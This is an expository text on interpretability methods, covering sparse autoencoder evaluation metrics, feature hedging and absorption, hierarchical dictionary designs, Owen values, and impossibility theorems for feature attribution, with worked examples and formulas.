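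The experiment compared linear probes with four types of SAE, using the sentences' activations in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. ReLU SAEs use the standard sparsity penalty, and top-k SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active latents. SpADE SAEs make weaker assumptions about how the network arranges concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) are trained on the difference between the activations for two sentences.

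Their first measure is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For each value of a concept, such as "past", they find the latent whose activation correlates best with it in the training sentences. They then calculate the correlation on the test sentences:

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(aⱼ, zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the label, aⱼ is the activation of the chosen latent, ρ is their correlation, and n is the number of concepts. For a concept with several values, the MCC first averages over those values. An MCC of 1 means that each concept has a latent that tracks it perfectly, apart from its scale.

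The merged latent for tense and food shows why the concepts must be uncorrelated in the test sentences. On the original reviews, the latent correlates perfectly with both concepts, so the MCC is 1. On sentences where each concept occurs independently half the time, its correlation is 0.89 with tense and 0.45 with food, and the MCC falls to 0.67. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) warns more generally that when concepts are correlated, a high MCC doesn't show that a tool has recovered them.

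Two further scores show how a dictionary distributes concepts among its latents. A classifier predicts the concepts from the latents, and the researchers record how much each latent matters for each prediction. They then calculate

disentanglement of latent i = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

completeness of concept j = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

Rᵢⱼ is latent i's share of the total importance for concept j, and Pᵢⱼ is concept j's share of latent i's importance. There are K concepts and L latents. A latent that matters for only one concept has a disentanglement of 1, and one that matters equally for two of four concepts has 0.5. A concept that depends on a single latent has a completeness of 1, and one that depends equally on 10 of 1,000 latents has about 0.67. This completeness is unrelated to circuit completeness or efficiency.

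Probes had much higher MCCs than any SAE at correlations below 0.9. The scores of probes and SpADE SAEs held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, and probe scores dropped sharply from 0.9. SSAE scores held steady up to the highest setting, 1.0. Top-k SAEs and SSAEs scored best among the SAEs trained on the generated sentences. SAEs trained on general text scored about as well as those two, and much better for past tense. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who knows which concepts to look for, unless the concepts almost always occur together in the training data.

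The SSAE result is consistent with the argument about perfect correlation. If two concepts always changed together, the difference between any two sentences would contain both changes or neither. But Mueller and colleagues say that sentences not about science had an even mix of sentiments. So even at the highest correlation setting, some positive sentences were not about science, and a method could use them to separate the two concepts.

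All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents responded to one concept, and low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. Probes restricted to a limited number of latents generally needed about 10 before their performance levelled off, and those on ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50. These SAEs would therefore fail a requirement that a single latent carry each concept, even for a concept as simple as tense.

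### How a narrow dictionary mixes concepts

An SAE with too few latents may mix correlated concepts even if they often occur separately. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this effect hedging and trace it to the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty, by contrast, caused the merger of tense and food.

Suppose a network adds a direction p to its activations when a sentence mentions food, and also adds c when the food is soup. Both directions have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Food occurs without soup in 10% of sentences, soup occurs in 30%, and the rest mention neither. An SAE has a single latent with direction

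u = p cos θ + c sin θ

Its weights are tied, meaning that it uses the same direction to read the activations h and to rebuild them. The latent's activation is u · h and the reconstruction is (u · h)u, so the squared error is ‖h‖² − (u · h)². On average this is

0.7 − 0.1 cos²θ − 0.3 (cos θ + sin θ)²

The first term is the average squared length of the activations, 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2. Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2θ = 6, so θ is about 40.3°. The best latent is therefore about 0.76 parent and 0.65 child.

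| Latent | Share of p (food) | Share of c (soup) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Soup only | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Best mixture | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The mixture has less than a sixth of the error of the pure food latent, but it misdescribes individual sentences. For a sentence about bread, the true activations are p, but the reconstruction is 0.58p + 0.49c, which includes about half the soup direction. A sparsity penalty barely changes the result because soup never occurs without food, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent active on more sentences. If food occurs alone in 30% of sentences and with soup in only 10%, the best latent still contains 0.29 of the soup direction.

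Hedging can also occur when neither concept contains the other. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on two concepts that could each occur alone. When the concepts were positively correlated, the latent mixed them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. SAEs with two latents recovered both concepts in each case.

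Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real language model, so the researchers tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the result with the same SAE trained equally long without the additions. If the old latents had been mixing in concepts that now had their own latents, their directions should have shifted along those of the new latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it exceeded the shift along random directions at every size up to 65,536. In one case, a new latent for web page style sheets had its largest effect on an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link to them.

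Dictionaries for a model of sleep recordings show a similar pattern. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports that the share of latents responding to more than one domain, such as sleep stage, demographics or disease, falls as the dictionary grows. The paper therefore attributes the mixing in small dictionaries to their size rather than to the model. A team that finds a merged latent can check for this by retraining with more latents. If the concepts separate, the dictionary was too small, but if they stay merged, the cause may still be the sparsity penalty rather than the model. Larger dictionaries also have more absorption.

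### Reading one concept and changing another

The high disentanglement scores in Mueller and colleagues' study suggested that changing one latent would affect only one concept. To test this, they steered the models, which means changing activations in order to change behaviour. They took the latent most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their selectivity score is

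selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|

For a sentiment such as "positive", the sum covers the eight values of voice, tense and domain. At a selectivity of 0.25, the changes for these values add up to four times the intended change, so they average half its size. The table gives the mean scores at two levels of correlation in the SAEs' training data.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, 0.9 |
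|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Some individual latents did better, with scores up to 1.29. But steering a latent usually changed several unrelated concepts, even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the probe instead of their correlation with the concept gave larger changes and slightly lower selectivity.

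Interactions between latents don't explain the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Suppose one latent raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and another does the reverse. Steering both raises each concept by 3, so the effects add exactly, but neither latent is selective. Requiring latents not to interact would therefore not make steering selective.

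The study used only four concepts and simple generated sentences, and it measured selectivity at one rather high steering strength. Lower strengths might have fewer side effects. The study also judged the effects mainly with a probe instead of the text the models wrote.

The best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one for changing it selectively, partly for geometric reasons. Suppose a network represents past tense by the direction (1, 0) and food by (0.6, 0.8), which overlap like the directions for "December" and "Christmas". A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for past tense and 0 for food, and one with weights (0, 1.25) gives 0 for past tense and 1 for food, so each reads only its own concept. Adding the first probe's weights to the activations raises the tense reading by 1.56 but also lowers the food reading by 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the tense reading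 by 1 and leaves the food reading unchanged.

Even the second direction may have side effects if later layers also use it for something else, and no test on these activations alone can rule that out. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected latents by a score based on their activations and then steered them slightly. The scores were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. They also had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, so an engineer who relied on them would often have steered the model the wrong way.

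Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap between detection and control in image generators. SAE latents correctly located an unwanted concept, but suppressing it through those latents left visible artefacts in 43.1% to 61% of images, compared with 1% or 2% normally. With one method, using the latents only to find the affected patches and then replacing them cut the rate from 57% to 16.3%.

### Separate requirements for reading and changing

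A specification for a tool that reads concepts could include these requirements: "On test sentences where the listed concepts vary independently, the output for each concept must have a correlation of at least 0.85 with its own label and at most 0.1 with any other label. If no training sentence separates two concepts, the tool must report the pair and return no separate directions for them." The right thresholds depend on the use. Without the limit on other labels, the merged latent, with a correlation of 0.89, would pass as a detector of past tense. The output may combine several latents, since a monitor doesn't need a single latent to represent the concept.

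A tool for changing concepts needs a different requirement, such as "An edit to tense must change the tense of at least 90% of the sentences the model writes, and change any other listed concept in at most 5%. The report must include both figures at several edit strengths, along with any loss of fluency." This requirement measures the model's text, so a direction that only satisfies a probe will not pass. The specification should also let the tool report that it can read a concept but not change it separately. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models for brain recordings that includes such a category for concepts. In some cases, neither age nor signs of disease could be suppressed without affecting the other.

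The 5% limit can't apply to every pair of concepts. An edit that makes a sentence about soup must also make it about food, so the specification has to exempt changes that follow from the meaning of the target concept.

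## Hierarchy: when one concept contains another

Every dog is an animal, so a tool that lists the concepts in a sentence about a dog could reasonably give any of three reports.

| Report | Suitable use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | A brief description of one sentence | Anyone who counts sentences about animals has to know every kind of animal and add them up |
| "Animal" and "dog" | Counting, filtering or editing everything under the parent | The list grows with each level, so a labrador brings "labrador", "dog", "mammal" and "animal" |
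| A tree with "dog" under "animal" | Studying how a network divides a general concept into specific ones | Someone has to check the links as well as the concepts |

A tree also allows only one parent per concept, but a guide dog is both a dog and a working animal. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by treating each concept as a set of examples and ordering the sets by containment. The result is a lattice, in which one set can lie inside several others. A lattice built from a dictionary's latents reflects which latents activate on the same examples, so it need not match human categories.

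If the tool has to explain the mechanism, what it should report also depends on how the network represents the concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A tool that reported only "corgi" would not show that structure.

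### How training silences the parent

Suppose a network adds the direction a to its activations when a sentence mentions an animal, and also adds d when the animal is a dog. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. A sentence about a cat then produces the activation a, and a sentence about a dog produces a + d. Either of two dictionaries, each with two latents, can reconstruct these activations exactly.

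| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "animal" latent | a | a |
| Direction of the "dog" latent | d | (a + d)/√2 |
| Active on a cat | "Animal" at 1 | "Animal" at 1 |
| Active on a dog | "Animal" at 1, "dog" at 1 | "Dog" at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

SAE training penalizes the sum of the latents' activations (the L1 penalty). In the second dictionary, the "dog" latent already supplies the animal direction a, so the "animal" latent must be 0 on dogs, or the reconstruction would include a twice. A standard SAE can easily learn this. If the "animal" latent's encoder weights are a − d, its activation is 1 on a cat and 0 on a dog.

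A person who looks at the sentences that activate this latent will see cats, horses and sparrows, and label it "animal". The latent actually means "animal other than a dog", a phenomenon called absorption.

If the dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every kind of animal, each of these latents can include the direction a. The "animal" latent is then redundant, and training can use it for something else. This is splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. Someone who wants to filter out sentences about animals can still combine the specific latents, if they can find them all. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the dictionary seems to contain an "animal" latent.

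### Composite latents

Before absorption had a name, Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations such as "blue square", and that these can crowd out latents for rarer concepts. Suppose a dictionary has three latents for three concepts, two of which are common and often occur together, while the third is rare. Training may produce one latent for each common concept alone and one for both together, which leaves none for the rare concept.

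Suppose that, in the SAE objective given earlier, the three directions are perpendicular with length 1, λ is 0.1, and the first two concepts occur together in 20% of sentences. The combined latent then lowers the average loss by about 0.011. Leaving out the third concept adds about 0.9 to the loss each time it occurs, so replacing its latent with the combined one lowers the average loss if the third concept occurs in fewer than about 1.2% of sentences.

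Till used the argument to reinterpret a result from Anthropic. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while an SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the network's own concepts might be even more finely divided. On Till's account, the network may instead have one direction for "the" and others for the topics, and the SAE combines them. The result fits both explanations, so splitting alone is not evidence of how finely a network divides its concepts.

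Till proposed penalizing latents whose directions overlap. In a reader's quick test on a small model, the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. But if the network's own directions overlap, like those for "December" and "Christmas", latents trained with the penalty would misrepresent them.

### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the effect with four invented concepts in perpendicular directions. One occurred in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made the second concept occur only with the first, without changing how often it occurred. The SAE learned the pattern in the table above and still recovered the two independent concepts perfectly.

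For a test on real models, the researchers needed a parent concept with a known answer for every case, so they chose the first letter of a word. For example, "starts with S" is a parent, and each word that starts with S is a child. They trained probes to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did.

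One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A second latent, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, activated instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "S" component from the latent before ablating it, so the "short" latent was supplying the first-letter information for that word in place of the "S" latent.

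To measure how often this happens, they count a word as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

- The probe identifies the letter correctly.
- Every latent that normally stands for the letter is silent.
- Another latent, whose direction overlaps with the probe's, has a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe gets right. It was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including SAEs for two other language models and some that limit the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakly active. It also fails in the last third or so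 of Gemma's layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

Chanin and colleagues distinguish these blind spots from harmless splitting. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", and together they covered the letter well. Absorption matters more than splitting for someone who uses a latent to detect bias or deception, because the cases the latent misses follow no rule the user could guess.

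### Why an optimal dictionary cannot report both

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that absorption or something like it is unavoidable under the standard objective. In an optimal dictionary, if one latent is active only when another is, the two have identical directions.

A small change to the dictionary with separate latents shows why. On a dog, both latents start at 1.

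1. Lower the "animal" latent on dogs to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.
2. Tilt the direction of the "dog" latent from d to d + εa. The reconstruction is still a + d.
3. Rescale the tilted direction to length 1, which raises the activation of the "dog" latent to √(1 + ε²).

The penalty on a dog is now 1 − ε + √(1 + ε²). For ε = 0.1 this is about 1.905, which is below 2, and it keeps falling until ε = 1, where the "animal" latent reaches 0 and the penalty is 1.41. Nothing changes on other sentences, because the "dog" latent is inactive there. The first step is possible only because the "animal" latent is active on every dog. If it were 0 on some dogs, lowering it further would require a negative activation, which the SAE doesn't allow.

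If the two directions are at an angle θ instead of perpendicular, a small ε saves about ε(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless they coincide. Dorrell's general condition covers a whole dictionary at once. For a pair of latents that are sometimes inactive, it requires −cos θ to lie within the range of

z_C / m_C − 1

on sentences where the other latent is inactive. Here z_C is the activation of one latent and m_C is its average over all sentences. If "dog" is never active without "animal", the only value in the range is −1, so cos θ must be 1. After absorption, "dog" is active while "animal" is silent. If dogs occur in 10% of sentences and always activate the latent equally, the range runs from −1 to 9, which allows any angle.

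The theorem therefore rules out reporting "animal" and "dog" as two active latents, even if the network represents both. A team that requires this report can't get it by training a standard SAE more carefully. The team also can't infer from an inactive "animal" latent that the network doesn't use the fact that dogs are animals. The team could instead have the tool report "animal" whenever any latent on a list is active, but then someone has to make sure the list is complete.

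The same theory predicts that splitting has no natural stopping point. If a sentence activates two latents, a new latent that points along their sum can rebuild it with a lower penalty. With enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, and to computer code. In French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active almost everywhere, including whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. A team could easily check for such violations as a warning that a dictionary no longer suits its data.

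The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an idealized dictionary whose activations can take any non-negative values. A real SAE has to compute its activations with a simple encoder, and training may not find the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on 256 invented concepts in 64 dimensions, with varying numbers of parent–child pairs. In theory, an optimal dictionary would merge such pairs, at least when there are only two concepts. No SAE merged any pair, and none recovered all the concepts. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents resembled no single concept. Another 3,300 runs with the usual training method gave the same result.

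An unusually high 23% to 48% of these SAEs' latents were active at a time, 10 to 28 times the true share of active concepts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about SAEs as sparse as those Chanin and colleagues tested. It does show that a team can't determine what training will produce just by ruling out one failure in theory or predicting another.

### Dictionaries designed to keep the parent

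Researchers have responded by changing the objective or the structure of the SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls. The smallest group has to rebuild the activations alone, the next group has to do so with the help of the first, and so on. Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

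Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where h stands for the activations and ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose "animal" is in the first group and "dog" is only in the second. On a dog, the first group has an error of 1 if "animal" is active and 2 if it is silent. Absorption now costs 1 in squared error, which is more than it saves unless the sparsity penalty is very strong.

On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents in five nested groups and an average of 40 active latents had an absorption rate of 0.05, versus 0.49 for a comparable SAE without nesting. It also needed only one latent per first letter, while the other SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

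The first group is a narrow dictionary, so hedging can mix part of the dog direction into its "animal" latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run. A Matryoshka SAE's output can include both "animal" and "dog", but it doesn't show which latent is the parent.

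Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE for more specific concepts. The one for "dog", for example, represents breeds. It runs only when "dog" is active, and at most one breed can be active at a time. The reconstruction adds the dog direction to a correction for the breed. On Gemma 2 2B, this hierarchical SAE had less absorption than a standard one and reconstructed the activations better. With 64 children per parent, it matched a standard SAE that took four times as much computation.

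It was also more consistent across languages. The researchers compared the eight most active latents at the end of a text with those at the end of its translation, and counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets. For English and French, this count averaged 8.4 out of 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. But the tree has only two levels, and the top-level latents can still absorb one another.

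*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more levels and examines what should count as a parent. Earlier work counted one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. Cao and colleagues found that this test produces false pairs. One latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" passed as its child. Another latent was active on 20% of all words and had no clear meaning, yet it counted as the parent of many others.

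They add a second condition. A probe finds the direction d* that best separates the child's examples from other text, and the pair gets the score

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the directions of the two latents. For a dog, suppose the probe finds the direction (a + d)/√2. The pair "animal" and "dog" then scores 0.71, because each direction supplies part of what the probe finds. A latent for time whose direction is perpendicular to both would score 0 as a parent.

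In a Tree SAE, a child can be active only if its parent is, and each level must improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. During training, an algorithm moves unused children to parents that need more of them. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and better reconstruction. They also found far more pairs that met both conditions, though some of that advantage is expected because their training encourages those conditions. The rigid structure leaves many latents that never activate, and some of the learned pairs still fail the second condition.

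An SAE can reconstruct well and still represent hierarchy poorly. Cao and colleagues also tested the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), another design for hierarchical concepts. It reconstructed best of all the SAEs they compared, but had more absorption than an ordinary top-k SAE.

| Design | Report it can give | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | "Animal" and "dog" | Slightly worse reconstruction, longer training, no links between latents |
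| Hierarchical SAE | A tree with two levels | One active child per parent, absorption among the top-level latents |
| Tree SAE | A tree with several levels | Many unused latents, some false links |

A requirement that rules out absorption has to apply to each child concept separately. If 3% of the sentences about animals are about dogs, an "animal" latent that misses all of them can still detect the other 97%. The requirement could be: "For each kind of animal in the test list, the 'animal' output must be active on at least 95% of the sentences that mention it." This leaves the team free to use one latent, a combination of latents or a probe.

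### Predicting when the children disappear

A dictionary can also keep the parent concept and lose its children. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also calls this absorption, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues measured. The *HiPACE* paper considers a family such as apple, banana and pear, where each child's direction is v + αrᵢ. Here v is common to all fruit, rᵢ is specific to one fruit, and α is the strength of the specific part. The directions v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

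Suppose a text activates k children, and the objective charges λ for each active latent, whatever its activation. A dictionary with a latent for each child rebuilds the activations exactly and pays λk. A dictionary with only the parent pays λ, plus a squared error of α²k for the missing specific parts. The parent alone is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three. With one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. Distinct concepts are therefore most at risk of being merged when they resemble each other and often occur together. A team that needs to keep them separate could use the formula to judge whether its penalty is too strong.

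In simulations, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This is weak evidence about training, because the simulations only compared the losses of the two dictionaries. SAEs trained on similar data came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, using word families from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the parent than they matched the children on average. Families with a higher threshold should keep their children more easily, so the correlation between threshold and this gap should be negative. On the 50 families used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. They then fixed the method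 and applied it to new families, where the correlation was −0.605 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 across 41 at layer 11.

To check that the correlations depended on real families, they replaced the children with words from other families and repeated the analysis 500 times. The shuffled groups didn't reproduce them (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles).

The result on unseen families is fairly strong evidence that SAE directions reflect family structure, but weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers had preregistered a different measure, which failed. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41, which they traced mainly to family size. The WordNet tests also used family size as a proxy for the number of children active at once, and the SAEs had a fixed limit on active latents instead of a penalty for each one. The shuffled groups didn't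 control for word frequency. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to name the parent category, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The experiment therefore can't show that the model uses the parent separately from its children.

### The Owen value

Attribution tools face a similar choice when their inputs form groups. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains at least one of the words "cold", "stale" and "rude", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three, whichever word is added first raises the output to 1 and the others add nothing. Each word is equally likely to be first, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. But a restaurant manager may want to know whether the complaint is about the kitchen or the waiters. Adding the scores for "cold" and "stale" gives the kitchen 2/3, only because the customer used two words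 for it.

The Owen value divides the credit differently. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it averages over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. If "cold" and "stale" form a group, four orders remain:

| Order | Word that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Cold, stale, rude | Cold |
| Stale, cold, rude | Stale |
| Rude, cold, stale | Rude |
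| Rude, stale, cold | Rude |

"Cold" and "stale" get 1/4 each and "rude" gets 1/2. For an input i in a group G with g members, where there are m groups in all, the formula is

Σ_H Σ_S [ |H|! (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here H is any set of the other groups, Q contains all the inputs in the groups in H, and S is any set of inputs in G other than i. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes this as applying the Shapley value twice, first between the groups and then within each one. The scores within a group add up to the group's own Shapley value, a property that *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses to keep explanations consistent between levels. In the example, the kitchen gets 1/2 whether the tool reports the group's score or adds up the scores of its words.

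Grouping also solves the earlier problem in which duplicating one input of an OR model raised the total credit for the same information. If the copy and the original form a group, their total credit stays at 1/2.

As a tradeoff, the Owen value doesn't fully satisfy the symmetry axiom. "Cold" and "rude" have the same effect in every combination, but they get different scores because they belong to groups of different sizes. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) notes that the Owen value still satisfies efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom, and symmetry within a group.

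Owen values can also take less computation than Shapley values. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with six inputs in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of an input in the group of two needs eight comparisons, while its Shapley value needs 32. *ShapBPT* and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extend the method to images, where small regions lie inside larger ones.

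None of this determines what the groups should be. If "stale" and "rude" were grouped instead, for example because they appear in the same sentence, "cold" would get 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. *Shapley Sets* (2023) derives the groups from the function itself by separating inputs that don't interact. In the example all three words interact, so they would form one group with a score of 1, which doesn't help the manager choose between the kitchen and the waiters. The grouping depends on the question, so it belongs in the specification: "Group the words by the department they concern, using the attached list, and report Owen values for the words and totals for the departments."

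## Checking whether the requirements can all be met

Before building a tool, a team can check its list of requirements for three problems by working out on paper what the list requires for a few very small models. The requirements may contradict one another, so that no tool can meet them all. They may be consistent but force the tool to give the same report about two models that call for different decisions. Or they may allow several conflicting reports about one model.

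### A contradiction on a constant function

A specification might require attributions to add up to the model's output and require any input the model never uses to get an attribution of zero. No tool can meet both requirements for a model that always returns 5. The model uses none of its inputs, so every attribution must be 0, and the attributions can't add up to 5.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that stating efficiency without a baseline leads to a contradiction. With a baseline, the attributions for a constant model only have to add up to 0. They also found that simple attempts to apply the dummy axiom at a single point contradict the other axioms. In the OR model with both inputs at 1, for example, such an axiom would give both inputs zero attribution, but efficiency requires the attributions to add up to 1.

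Some contradictions depend on facts outside the list of requirements. The requirements that a ranking of inputs be faithful, stable and full conflict only because retraining can reverse the order of correlated inputs. Dorrell's theorem shows that a request for separate "animal" and "dog" latents conflicts with the objective that trains the SAE.

### Fixing the simplest answers first

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also ask how much freedom efficiency, dummy and linearity leave once there is a baseline x′. If a model reads only one input, efficiency and dummy already settle the report, because that input must get the whole change in output. Linearity extends this to sums of such models, which include every linear model. Any other smooth model is a linear approximation plus a remainder R, so its attributions are

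φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

Here ∇f(x₀) lists the model's slopes at a chosen point x₀, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is "gradient times input", an early attribution method. For d inputs between 0 and 1, the size of the second term is at most LdM/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature and L limits how much the attributions can change when the model changes slightly.

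Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms bring every method close to gradient times input and are too restrictive. Their argument is convincing for nearly linear models, but less so for others. For x² at an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives 2, while efficiency requires 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy the three axioms, yet they divide the output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ very differently between the two inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to piecewise linear networks by smoothing the corners. As the smoothing shrinks, however, the curvature at each corner grows without limit, and so does the bound.

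Their alternative keeps linearity and replaces the other axioms with fixed answers for the simplest models. With two inputs, such a model outputs 1 inside a rectangle, where a < x₁ ≤ b and c < x₂ ≤ d, and 0 outside it. They give x₁ a score of d − c if it lies between a and b, and x₂ a score of b − a if it lies between c and d. When both conditions hold, the input with the narrower range gets more credit, because fewer values meet its condition.

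Small blocks of this kind can approximate any continuous model, and linearity adds up their scores. The result for x₁ is

∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other input varies evenly from 0 to 1. Other scores for the rectangle lead to other known methods.

This construction can't contradict itself, but the answer chosen for the rectangle may lead to unwanted scores in other cases. If the model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the formula gives x₂ a score of 0.5. Subtracting the model's overall average from every score would make this score 0. A team that builds up from simple cases still has to test the resulting formula on a model with an unused input.

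### Axioms that miss the question

Shapley values and integrated gradients each satisfy their own axioms, so each set of axioms is consistent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such attributions can still be useless for common questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output.

Suppose three lenders' models each take one input, the amount an applicant requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model outputs a score for how likely its lender is to approve the loan. The applicant's request is 1 and the baseline is 0.

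| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output just around 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises with x |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls as x rises |
| 3x − 1 up to 0.5, then x | −1 | 1 | 2 | Rises with x |

Because there is only one input, efficiency alone determines these attributions. The applicant can't tell from an attribution of 1 whether to ask for less, since the right answer for the first model is the opposite of the right answer for the second. The first and third models have different attributions even though they are identical above 0.5.

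The theorem treats the reader as someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the input. Specificity is the reader's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models with the second. For any method that satisfies efficiency and linearity,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

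In the example, a reader who sees an attribution of 1 and answers "rises" with probability p is right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities sum to 1, and a reader who tosses a coin already achieves that sum.

The theorem further assumes that the input can take every value in some interval around its current one, and that the baseline sometimes falls outside the range the question concerns. It also requires the possible models to include ones that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this last condition, but linear models, which attributions describe correctly, do not.

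The linearity axiom here is weaker than the one used to justify integrated gradients. It applies only to additive models, which sum a separate function of each input. In these models, each input must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem therefore covers any efficient method that meets this condition, regardless of how it handles interactions between inputs.

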